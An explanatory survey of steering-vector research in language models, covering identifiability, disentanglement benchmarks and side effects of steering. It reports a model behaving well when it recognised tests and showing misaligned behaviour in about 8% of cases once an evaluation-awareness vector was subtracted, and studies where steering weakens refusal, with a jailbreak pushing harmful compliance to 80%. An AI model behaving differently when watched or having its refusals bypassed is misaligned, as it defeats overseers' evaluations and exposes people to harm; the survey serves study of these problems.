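Researchers can use activations as evidence as well as behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the researcher can observe the activations at one layer, but they define equivalent vectors by the output alone. By comparing paired texts that differ in one concept, the researcher can record how the activation changes, even if part of that change has no effect on the next word. The researcher may therefore be able to identify a direction even when the output does not determine it.

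### The causal ladder

Whether the remaining ambiguity is a problem depends on what someone wants to claim about the vector. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose using vocabulary from causal inference to make such claims explicit. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. The evidence may narrow the answer only to an equivalence class, a set of candidates that the evidence cannot distinguish. For example, if only one of two iron filings is magnetized, looking at them and weighing them leaves both in the same class, but a magnet separates them.

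They sort questions about models by the three rungs of a ladder due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. With refusal as the example, the rungs are:

- **Association:** Do the activations predict whether the model will refuse a request? A probe can answer this.
- **Intervention:** Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? A steering experiment can answer this for the prompts it covers.
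- **Counterfactual:** On one particular prompt where the model complied with a harmful request, what change to the activation would have made it refuse?

Evidence for a weaker claim, such as a correlation, does not support a stronger one, such as a causal effect. For example, a probe may predict refusal from an activation only because an earlier layer encodes something else that affects both.

The obvious quantity to estimate for a steering vector is the effect of adding it, meaning the average trait score with αv added minus the average score without it. An experiment identifies this effect for the tested prompts, even if other vectors have the same effect. It doesn't establish that v is the model's variable for politeness, because v might combine several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model doesn't use when nobody steers it. To support that claim, Joshi and colleagues would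 want evidence that v keeps working on new kinds of text, that its effects are specific and, ideally, that changing it combines with the model's other computations as a politeness variable should. Steering also shows at most that a vector is sufficient to produce a behaviour, not that the model needs it, since other routes to the same behaviour may exist.

They also tried to measure how often researchers overreach. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers about model internals and found that roughly half can be read as saying more than the method supports. That figure depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims, and they acknowledge that such wording may just be convention.

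Counterfactual questions are also easier to answer in neural networks than the ladder may suggest. A doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, but a researcher can run the same prompt twice with the same random seed, adding the vector in only one of the runs. This shows directly what the vector would have done in that case. Counterfactuals about concepts remain difficult, because to learn what the activation would have been if the request had been equally harmful but more polite, someone has to write that request, and the rewriting may change more than politeness. Joshi and colleagues leave open when replacing activations answers a counterfactual question.

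### The pragmatic reply

Many researchers who steer models aren't trying to discover the model's variables. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why the interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They recommend judging methods by their results on a proxy task, an objective test where success would be real evidence of progress towards the final goal. They also recommend starting with simple methods such as prompting, probing and steering, and Google DeepMind's summary advises designing new ones only after these have failed. On this view, good results on the task are enough to justify using a steering vector.

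Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but it had also become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. This result was useful even without proof that the vector was the only possible one, because it showed that the 0% rate could not be trusted.

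The 8% figure describes how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test only if the vector reduced the suspicion without also weakening the model's restraint. Another vector might lower the signs of suspicion equally well but disturb other concepts and produce a different rate. Comparisons with random vectors and with vectors for unrelated concepts can help rule out such side effects. Supporting the figure requires evidence beyond the proxy score, though the vector need not be unique.

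Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the pragmatic approach, warns that a proxy can diverge from the goal as researchers optimize for the proxy.

Both camps cite the same failure as support. Researchers had hoped that probes built on a few sparse-autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. Nanda and colleagues take this as evidence for the value of proxy tasks, because they had learned much less from months of improving reconstruction and sparsity scores. Joshi and colleagues attribute the failure to training data that did not determine which features should generalize, and they argue that identifiability theory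 makes such failures predictable. The pragmatists have the stronger evidence here, since a test on unfamiliar data did reveal the problem, while Joshi and colleagues say they have not yet validated their framework by predicting failures in advance. But the test could reveal only a failure that someone had thought to look for, and an explicit list of assumptions suggests where to look.

### What each use requires

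Joshi and colleagues suggest that different tasks need different degrees of identification. Classifying texts requires recovery only up to an invertible linear map and a constant shift, because a linear readout then exists. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires recovering each element separately, up to order and scale. For steering, they propose an intermediate standard under which the method must separate groups of related concepts but may mix concepts within a group.

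That standard is enough for steering only if the user does not care about differences within the group. If sentiment and politeness fall into the same group, it permits a vector that makes a review more positive and ruder. Someone who wants to change sentiment alone needs the direction a₁ itself. What matters is therefore which changes the user would object to, and the answer differs between uses that all go by the name of steering:

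| Use | What the evidence must establish | Would another vector with the same trait score do? |
|---|---|---|
| Making one product's replies more formal | It works on that product's inputs, with acceptable side effects | Yes, if it passes the same checks for side effects |
| Changing one concept and no others | Other concepts stay fixed | Only if it also leaves them fixed |
| Auditing a model by suppressing its suspicion of tests | The change in behaviour comes from reduced suspicion | Only if it passes the same controls |
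| Monitoring a trait in unsteered text | The dot product with the activation tracks the trait | Not necessarily |
| Claiming that the model represents the trait along v | The evidence determines v up to scale, and the model uses it | No, its existence counts against the claim |

Even an exact null-space ambiguity would cause trouble in monitoring. Suppose that the third entry of an activation never affects the model's output. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) are then interchangeable for steering. But their dot products with the activation (2, 1, 5) are 2 and 7, and the second reading changes with the third entry even though that entry has no effect on what the model writes. Testing a vector only by steering with it would not reveal this problem, so a vector used for monitoring needs its own test on labeled texts like those the monitor will read.

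## Whether separate features give separate control

Mueller and colleagues found that turning up a feature that responds only to sentiment does not necessarily change only sentiment. In their experiments, they used sentences for which they knew the value of every concept.

### Four known concepts

The researchers wrote a grammar that builds English sentences from templates and word lists. Each sentence has a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For instance, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and scientific. The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

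The concepts normally vary independently, but for some experiments the researchers raised the correlation between positive sentiment and science in the training data, to as high as 1. They kept the test sentences balanced, so a feature that merged positivity with science would score badly.

Mueller and colleagues compared linear probes with four kinds of autoencoder, using activations from two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoders were ReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs, sparse shift autoencoders, and SpADE, a type of SAE that turns on a feature when the activation lies close to a learned point.

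### How separate the features look

The simplest score is the mean correlation coefficient. For each concept value, such as "past tense", researchers find the feature that correlates with it most strongly in the training data. They then measure that correlation on the test sentences and average the results across concept values. The score is 1 if every concept value has a feature that correlates perfectly with it, but a low score does not show what went wrong.

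Four further scores distinguish the possible failures. They are calculated from Pᵢⱼ, the importance of feature i to a classifier that predicts concept j, scaled so that each feature's importances add up to 1 across concepts.

- **Disentanglement** is 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ for feature i, with the logarithm scaled so that the score runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 if the feature helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them.
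- **Completeness** applies the same formula to a single concept and all the features that help to predict it. It is 1 if one feature does all the work, and it falls as the concept spreads over more features.
- **Informativeness** is the accuracy of a probe that predicts the concept from all the features together.
- **Explicitness** is high if a very simple probe is enough.

The SAEs scored high on every measure except completeness. To see how widely the concepts were spread across features, the researchers trained probes that could use only a limited number of them. For most types of autoencoder, the probes improved little beyond about ten features, but for ReLU SAEs they were still improving at 50.

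High informativeness and explicitness correspond to recovery up to a linear map. Steering a single concept calls for a stronger kind of recovery, up to order and scale, which also requires high completeness.

Moderate co-occurrence did little harm to these correlation scores. The scores of probes and SpADE barely changed as the correlation between the concepts rose to 0.5, and probes scored highest until it reached about 0.9. The scores of sparse shift autoencoders stayed level even at 1, which Mueller and colleagues attribute to the theory behind them. But the theorem does not cover that case, because it requires pairs of texts in which only one of the concepts changes. The averaging may also hide some damage, since positive sentiment and science together make up only about 15% of the score.

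### Steering the same features

To steer a concept value, the researchers took the feature that correlated with it best and set it to five times its maximum in the training data. Probes at the model's final layer then measured the change in the log odds of every concept value. Two ratios summarize the results:

selectivity of a feature = |change in its target| / sum of |changes in the values of other concepts|

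independence of a concept value = |change from steering its own feature| / sum of |changes from steering other concepts' features|

The sums leave out other values of the same concept, because making a sentence more "past" necessarily makes it less "present". The ratios can exceed 1, and a perfectly selective feature would have infinite selectivity. A feature that moved every concept value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, depending on how many values the other concepts have.

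| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: independence | Gemma: selectivity | Gemma: independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

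These are averages, and the best single feature had a selectivity of 1.29. Changing a sentiment feature should leave eight other concept values unchanged. A selectivity of 0.25 means that each of these moves, on average, half as much as the target, and at 0.84 each moves about 15% as much. Co-occurrence in the autoencoders' training data does not seem to be the main cause of the side effects, because average selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons.

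Mueller and colleagues had instead expected that steering might fail to change its target concept but would rarely change anything else, because each feature responded to one concept while each concept was spread over many features.

One possible reason for the surprise is that the correlational scores test how a feature reads the activation, while steering uses the direction the feature writes. Take the unbalanced reviews from the discussion of contrastive steering, where h = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂. A linear autoencoder could represent them as

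h = c₁(a₁ + 0.8a₂) + (c₂ − 0.8c₁)a₂

The reconstruction is exact, and the first feature's value is c₁, so the feature tracks sentiment perfectly. But steering with it adds a₁ + 0.8a₂, which also raises politeness by 0.8.

Another weakness of disentanglement is that it depends on how much a classifier relies on each feature. If a feature responds to both sentiment and tense, but other features predict tense better, the classifier may use it only for sentiment, which makes the feature look unmixed.

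### Effects that add up

The researchers also steered two features at once, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times each feature's maximum. They compared the resulting change in log odds with the sum of the changes from steering each feature separately. The sums predicted the combined effects almost perfectly (R² between 0.98 and 1.00), even when the concepts were highly correlated in the training data.

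The effects of steering two features can add exactly even when each feature also changes a concept it wasn't meant to change. Suppose one feature raises sentiment by 2 and politeness by 1, while another raises sentiment by 0.5 and politeness by 3. Steering both raises sentiment by 2.5 and politeness by 4, the sum of their separate effects, although each feature changes both concepts.

Mueller and colleagues call such features disjoint and interpret their additive effects as evidence that the features act in separate subspaces. Additivity is weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because in a linear system the effects of any two vectors add, even if the vectors point the same way. Additivity is probably automatic for the sparse shift autoencoders. The researchers trained them on the final layer, which the probes also take as input, so the probes' scores should be a linear function of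 the edited activation.

The result is more informative for the other SAEs, which are used to edit the middle layer, because the effects still added up with about half of the model's layers between the edit and the probes. This suggests that measured side effects can be removed by combining features. If the effects in the example are also proportional to steering strength, using the first feature at 0.55 of its strength and the second at −0.18 raises sentiment by 1 and leaves politeness unchanged. Measuring the effects on politeness requires labels, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

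### Other explanations for the side effects

The low selectivity might come partly from how it was measured. Probes at the final layer were used as a proxy for what the model would write. On ordinary sentences, each probe predicted its own concept accurately and the others no better than chance. But setting a feature to five times its maximum may produce activations unlike any in the probes' training data, so the probe scores could shift without a matching change in the text.

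The few text samples in the paper show changes in the writing. After "Once upon a time", unsteered Gemma wrote about small children and a box of pencils. Steering towards science produced a story about a girl with congenital heart disease. This story is arguably sadder as well as more scientific. Measuring how often such side effects reach the text would require scoring many samples for all four concepts.

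The high steering strength can explain low selectivity only if effects are not proportional to strength. If they are proportional, doubling the strength doubles both the intended and unintended changes, and their ratio stays the same. The additivity result doesn't show whether effects are proportional, because the effects of two features can add even if neither is proportional to strength. Measuring selectivity at several strengths would show whether it falls as strength increases.

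Steering strength and later layers probably can't explain the side effects of the sparse shift autoencoders. If a feature has direction d and the probe for concept value j has weights wⱼ, raising the feature by t changes that probe's score by t(wⱼ · d), so t cancels in the selectivity ratio. Average selectivity was still only 0.29–0.50. Either the learned directions contained other concepts, or the probes were inaccurate along those directions.

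Steering only one feature per concept could also lower selectivity. Suppose ten features each raise the target by 1 and shift another concept by 1, up or down at random. If their effects add, steering all ten raises the target by 10 but typically shifts the other concept by only about 3, so selectivity roughly triples. If all ten shift the other concept the same way, steering them together does not improve selectivity. The experiment does not show which case is closer to the truth. Its steering results also include no difference-in-means vectors, so they do not show whether a method that uses labels would have been more selective.

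### Features that detect and features that control

The researchers chose each feature by how well it detected a concept, but such a feature may give little control over the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what it writes.

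They first list the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most, measured by the dot product of the feature's direction with each token's unembedding vector. For the input score, they take the tokens that most strongly activate the feature and calculate what fraction are on this list. For the output score, they boost the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how probable the highest-ranked token on the list becomes.

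In a sample of 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, those in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both.

One feature in layer 8 detected the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near 0. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, while strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced coherent text about hair.

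Arad and colleagues then tested the output score as a filter on AxBench, where steering scores range from 0 to 2. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31. They claim a two- to threefold improvement, but they measure it against AxBench's original figures of 0.19 and 0.14, which their features exceeded even before filtering. The filtered averages also exclude concepts whose features failed the filter, while the averages for competing methods include all concepts.

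This distinction does not explain the low selectivity that Mueller and colleagues found. They repeated their experiment with the features that had the largest estimated influence on the final-layer probe for the target concept. The effects became much larger but selectivity fell slightly, so a feature that strongly controls its target concept may strongly control other concepts too.

Later work also suggests that detecting a concept and controlling it are less distinct than they first appeared. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE features to the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature matched a tag such as "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. On AxBench, steering with the matched features scored close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. Adding the output-score filter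 improved the results only modestly. The topics may have been easier, since prompting also did better on these tags than on AxBench's original concepts. But steering almost matched prompting at getting the concept into the text, which it had not done with the features' original labels.

Using several features may also help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly statistically associated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering. Features that point in a similar direction to a probe tend to steer about equally well, which suggests adding related features that the statistical ranking misses. AxBench does not measure changes in other concepts, so it cannot be used to tell whether this improves selectivity.

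### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that does test whether changing one concept also changes others. It covers five kinds of entity, including cities, and gives the country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude for each of its 3,552 cities. To test a supposed continent feature, a researcher records its value while the model processes a sentence about Tokyo, then inserts that value while the model processes one about Paris. The model should then complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

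The cause score is the share of prompts on which the target attribute changes as intended. The isolation score is the share on which other attributes keep their original values. The disentanglement score is the average of the two. It measures the effects of an intervention, unlike the classifier-based score of the same name. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, in percent.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
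|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task distributed alignment search | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Leaving the model unchanged would score about 50 (0 for cause and 100 for isolation), because the test uses prompts that the model normally answers correctly. The SAE features therefore did no better than that. Huang and colleagues trained this SAE on a fairly small sample of Wikipedia sentences and selected its features with a linear classifier, so the result may understate what SAEs can do.

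Distributed alignment search learns a subspace by intervening on the model. It swaps the part of the activation in that subspace between two prompts about different cities, and adjusts the subspace until the model gives the other city's answer. The multi-task version, which also penalizes changes to other attributes, did best. This suggests that selective control is easier to get by training for it directly than by relying on separate features.

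Even the multi-task version could not separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. All five supervised methods failed on these pairs. Changing a city's country may reasonably change its language too, since people in a Japanese city would probably speak Japanese. This does not explain the failure on latitude and longitude, because neither determines the other.

More recent tests use larger SAEs and better ways of choosing features. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of SAE tests, includes a version of RAVEL that trains a mask to select which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured a disentanglement score of 0.71 and a cause score of 0.68 for a public SAE on Gemma 2 2B, which together imply an isolation score of about 0.74. The disentanglement score barely changed when Chanin repeated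 the evaluation with different random seeds.

SAE features still do worse than methods that learn directly from interventions. *MIB* (2025), another benchmark, swapped the part of an activation thought to hold the answer to a multiple-choice question. Averaged over layers, Gemma 2 2B's rate of giving the expected new answer was 88% with distributed alignment search, 82% with a mask over the entries of the activation, and 70% with a mask over SAE features.

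Fixing known defects in SAEs does not necessarily improve control. *C²R* (2026) introduced a training penalty that reduced feature splitting and absorption, but SAEs trained with the penalty scored about the same on RAVEL as those trained without it.

A good RAVEL score also does not mean that a single feature controls the attribute. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used RAVEL masks to find the features involved in changing a city's country in Gemma 2 2B. The masks selected between 2,828 and 12,900 features, depending on the type of SAE. They then removed each feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the logits changed. Of about 10,600 features with enough data, only 25 changed the logits in a consistent direction.

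Some of this variation is expected, because a feature for France should promote "French" after "People in Paris speak" and "Europe" after "Paris is in the continent of". The changes in logits can therefore differ between prompts even if the feature affects the concept consistently. Distinguishing this expected variation from an inconsistent effect would require measuring the effect on each attribute, as RAVEL does, while changing one feature at a time.

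## Whether steering one behaviour can leave the others alone

The tests of selective control on sentences and cities covered a short list of known concepts. People who steer chat models usually want to change something broader, such as how often the model refuses requests. Nobody has a complete list of the other behaviours that might also change, so researchers can at best steer one behaviour and check many others.

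### Five targets and 18 datasets

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, did this for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in versions trained to follow instructions. They steered each model towards five targets, one at a time:

- refusing fewer harmful requests, which shows how easily steering can disable a safeguard
- contradicting a supplied text less often (intrinsic hallucination)
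- inventing fewer facts (extrinsic hallucination)
- agreeing less often with toxic statements about social groups (explicit bias)
- relying less on stereotypes when answering questions (implicit bias)

After each intervention, they retested the model on 18 datasets. Besides the targets, these covered reasoning, truthfulness, moral judgement, political views and social behaviours such as sycophancy (agreeing uncritically with the user).

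They compared five methods. Two find a difference-in-means direction and remove it from the activations, one adds a difference-in-means vector, and two add a first principal component. For each method, they chose the layer and strength that worked best on the target, but rejected any choice that changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much. The standard setting therefore includes some protection against side effects.

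Their entanglement score summarizes the changes outside the target:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Improvements count as much as declines, and large changes count disproportionately. If steering shifts one of ten datasets by 30 points and leaves the other nine unchanged, the score is 9.5, the same as if all ten had shifted by 9.5 points.

Social behaviours and normative judgement (morality and politics) changed most, with entanglement above 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour worsened by 76 points. Removing refusal lowered scores on simple moral questions by up to 26 points, though it hardly affected them in Qwen. Reasoning scores barely changed, with entanglement below 2% throughout, so steering had not just damaged the models generally.

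*SteeringSafety* found that steering against hallucination also shifted political views, to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. The paper reports maximum shifts of 28 points to the left and 25 to the right, but its conference page gives 19 and 21.

Without the check on harmless prompts, entanglement often more than doubled for refusal and hallucination. Conditional steering, which intervenes only when a prompt's activation resembles a chosen vector, avoided much of that increase. But reducing intrinsic hallucination this way still made Llama more willing to answer harmful requests, far more biased and less moral.

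The side effects depended on the method as well as the target. In Llama, two methods reduced invented facts by similar amounts, but one also reduced contradictions of the supplied text while the other increased them. The two kinds of hallucination therefore don't always rise and fall together. Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may explain the side effects, but stress that their experiments don't establish a cause.

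Even an improvement on the target behaviour can be misleading. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social bias suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones, a difference that an overall bias score would not show.

### Vectors that contain refusal

There is good evidence for the cause of one side effect, an increase in the share of harmful requests a model answers. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, computed difference-in-means vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. They added these vectors to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and measured the share of harmful requests each model answered. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the self-awareness vector raised this share from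 4% to 42%. Combining the vector with a simple jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusal, raised it to 80%.

The meaning of a trait did not reliably predict its effect. For instance, steering towards coordination with other AIs made models answer fewer harmful requests. The cosine between a trait's vector and the refusal direction was a much better predictor. The researchers defined the refusal direction as the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts. Under one type of jailbreak, this cosine explained 85–91% of the variation in the vectors' effects in five of the models, but almost none in the smallest.

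The usual remedy for side effects is to make the steering vector orthogonal to the direction of whatever should stay the same. Removing the refusal component from the trait vectors in this way consistently weakened their effect on harmful requests.

### What orthogonalizing does

To protect politeness while steering sentiment in the two-concept example, a researcher would remove the part of a₁ that lies along a₂:

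a₁ − (a₁·a₂)a₂ = (1, 0) − 0.6(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

Whether this helps depends on how later layers read politeness from the activation. They might use the exact readout w₂ or a₂ itself.

| Vector added | Change in sentiment | Change in politeness if later layers use w₂ | Change in politeness if later layers use a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = (1, 0) | +1 | 0 | +0.6 |
| (0.64, −0.48) | +1 | −0.6 | 0 |

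Orthogonalizing removes a real side effect if later layers use a₂, but it creates one if they use w₂. The success with refusal suggests that the direction Li and colleagues removed was close to the one their models' later layers use.

A safer rule is to remove the component along the protected concept's readout rather than along its direction. For example, the unbalanced reviews gave the vector (1.48, 0.64), which is contaminated with politeness. Removing its component along w₂ gives (1.48, 0), which changes only sentiment. But this requires knowing the readout the model uses, which a probe only estimates. With more than two concepts, subtracting a multiple of w₂ could also disturb a third.

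### Warm without being sycophantic

A chatbot used for therapy should be warm but should not agree with everything its users say. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat warmer and less sycophantic by steering both behaviours at the same time.

Orthogonalizing here means changing the coordinates so that each trait's vector becomes its own axis, without removing anything from the steering vectors. With a₁ and a₂ as the trait vectors, it would turn the activation (2.6, 0.8) into (2, 1), the true values of sentiment and politeness. The method thus uses an exact readout for each trait but still writes along the trait's own vector.

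The new coordinates matter for a technique that sets a trait to a chosen value instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. Setting a second, overlapping trait can partly undo the first in the original coordinates, but with the new ones the result is the same whichever trait is set first.

The table shows how often the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer to a test question.

| Steering | Sycophantic | Warm |
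|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Sycophancy down | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Warmth up | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, ordinary addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, addition in new coordinates | 51.5% | 42.0% |
| Both, setting values in new coordinates | 51.5% | 43.0% |

The new methods recovered some warmth, but the model was still much colder than without steering. The change of coordinates can't explain the improvement for addition, because adding α to a trait's coordinate and converting back adds α times the original vector. A difference in steering strength is a more likely explanation.

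The training examples may be part of the problem. The researchers wrote the warmth examples to vary in tone, from very cold to very warm, but not in content or degree of agreement. But when they plotted the activations for both traits, the region for warm, unsycophantic answers was nearly empty. They suspect that some examples meant to show one trait also express the other. Changing coordinates can't supply the missing combination, as with other concepts that co-occur.

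They also tested ten pairs of traits with similar vectors, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs (cosine 0.87). They measured how much one trait's score varied as they changed the steering strength of the other. The average was 1.51 with ordinary addition and 0.83 when they set values in the new coordinates. Setting values in the original coordinates gave 0.36 if they steered the measured trait last and 0.98 if they steered it first. The main benefit of the new coordinates was therefore that the order of steering stopped mattering, though some interference remained.

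On Qwen3 8B, setting values in the new coordinates gave a wider range of control over the first trait than ordinary addition did when the second trait was turned down (0.69 versus 0.54), but a narrower range when it was turned up (0.38 versus 0.62).

### Giving in and changing one's mind

A model that changes its answer after a user objects may be giving in to pressure or responding to evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two separately in four open models. Each model first answered a question. If the answer was right, they suggested a wrong one without giving a reason and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer (unsupported yielding). If the answer was wrong, they gave the model a note supporting the right one and counted how often it corrected itself (rational updating).

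Before any intervention, three of the models gave up 50–74% of their right answers, and Qwen3 8B gave up 17%. All four corrected 54–64% of their wrong answers when shown the note.

Training a model to resist pressure often made it worse at using evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, such training made Llama 3.1 8B yield to pressure less, by 33 points, but also reduced how often it updated in response to evidence, by 54 points. Even when Ma and colleagues trained for both goals at once, they failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

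They then computed a vector for each behaviour by averaging the changes that the second message caused in the activation. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across models and datasets. On TruthfulQA, the two behaviours shared 32 to 45 of their 50 most influential neurons. They conclude that yielding and updating share internal mechanisms.

Some of this similarity follows from how they made the comparison. Each vector is the difference between a conversation with a second message and one without, so both include the effect of adding any second message. If each vector were the sum of this shared part and a distinct part, with all three parts orthogonal and equally long, their cosine would be 0.5. The same objection applies to the neurons. Using a neutral second message as the baseline, such as a request to repeat the answer, would remove much of the shared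 part.

They tried 36 steering settings on TruthfulQA, with and without making the two vectors orthogonal. A setting counted as selective if yielding did not increase and updating improved, both when the note came as a reference and when the user presented it as a personal claim. Orthogonalizing the vectors raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10, but in Llama 3.1 the number fell from 2 to 1. The best result for Gemma 3 came from vectors that were not orthogonal.

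The criterion is also lenient. The only Qwen setting that met it left yielding unchanged and raised updating by 1.3 points. An overcorrected vector could also meet it, even though it changes both concepts. For example, subtracting (0.64, −0.48) lowers the first concept by 1 and raises the second by 0.6.

### Behaviours that a model learned together

Hidden associations in a model are hard to study because nobody knows which ones exist. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created some deliberately. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictitious characters, each with two behaviours:

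- Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees.
- Quanquer is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity.
- Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships.

After this training, the model showed little or no sign of either behaviour. The researchers then computed a difference-in-means vector for the first behaviour of each pair. They added the vector at various layers and strengths and checked whether the second behaviour appeared. They repeated the test after removing the vector's component along the second behaviour's direction.

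| Character | Second behaviour, original vector | Second behaviour, after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | up to 60% | up to 70% |
| Quanquer | up to 90% | up to 80% |
| Ducky | up to 70% | up to 60% |

Both versions of the vector could produce the first behaviour in 100% of answers. The figures for the second behaviour are the highest reached across all layers and strengths, and the behaviour appeared only within limited ranges of each. With ten test questions per behaviour, each 10-point change probably represents a single answer. Removing the component therefore had no clear effect on how strongly steering could bring out the second behaviour, although the most effective layers and strengths shifted.

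Hahm and colleagues conclude that overlap between the two extracted directions can't fully explain the side effect. This is a careful conclusion, because a vector can change a behaviour's readout even when it is orthogonal to that behaviour's direction.

Two controls make it less likely that a contaminated vector explains the whole effect. Steering had no such effect in a model that had not been trained on the documents. Even without a steering vector, prompts that asked only for the first behaviour also brought out the second in 45–56% of the trained model's answers, but never in the untrained model's. Plausibly, the model has learned to represent each character as a whole, and later layers produce both behaviours once something activates that representation. If so, removing the direction for discouraging friendships would leave most of the representation of Ducky intact.

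### Three causes and how to tell them apart

These studies point to three different causes of side effects, each of which calls for a different response.

One is a contaminated vector, as with the trait vectors that weakened refusal. Better training data or removing the right component can fix this.

Another cause is shared downstream computation, where later layers also use the target to produce other behaviours. The fictitious characters are probably an example. Cleaning the vector will not help, because the link is in the rest of the model.

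Behaviours can also be linked in meaning, so that changing one should also change the other. A knowledgeable user's objection is some evidence that the model is wrong, even if the user gives no reason, so a model that ignores all unsupported objections will miss some justified corrections. In such cases, part of the "side effect" may be what a sensible person would expect.

An experiment on warmth and sycophancy could separate the three:

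1. Have people write replies to the same messages in all four combinations of warm or cold and sycophantic or not, and let other people judge the results. If nobody can write convincing replies that are warm but not sycophantic, the traits are linked in meaning.
2. Compute a new warmth vector by comparing warm and cold replies with the same degree of sycophancy. If steering with it no longer increases sycophancy, the old vector was contaminated.
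3. If sycophancy still increases, use the same replies to train sycophancy readouts at the steered layer and at later ones. Shared downstream computation predicts that the reading stays the same at the steered layer and rises afterwards. Resetting the later readings to their unsteered values should then remove the sycophancy and keep the warmth.

The third step needs readouts that remain accurate on steered activations, which researchers would have to check against the text the model writes.

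None of these studies carried out the whole sequence, which would also show how much each cause contributes when several operate at once. Suppose the original vector raised sycophancy by 20 points, the balanced vector raised it by 12, and resetting the later readings reduced the increase to 3. Contamination would then account for 8 points and later layers for 9, leaving 3 unexplained.

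## Why one steering vector works on some inputs and not on others

Most evaluations report a steering vector's average effect over many prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each prompt separately. They took 40 datasets of two-choice questions, mostly about a model's opinions and personality, and computed a difference-in-means vector for each dataset in both Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They defined a question's steerability as the slope of a line relating steering strength to the log odds of the desired answer, so a negative slope means that steering made the desired answer less likely. In several datasets, this happened on almost half of the questions.

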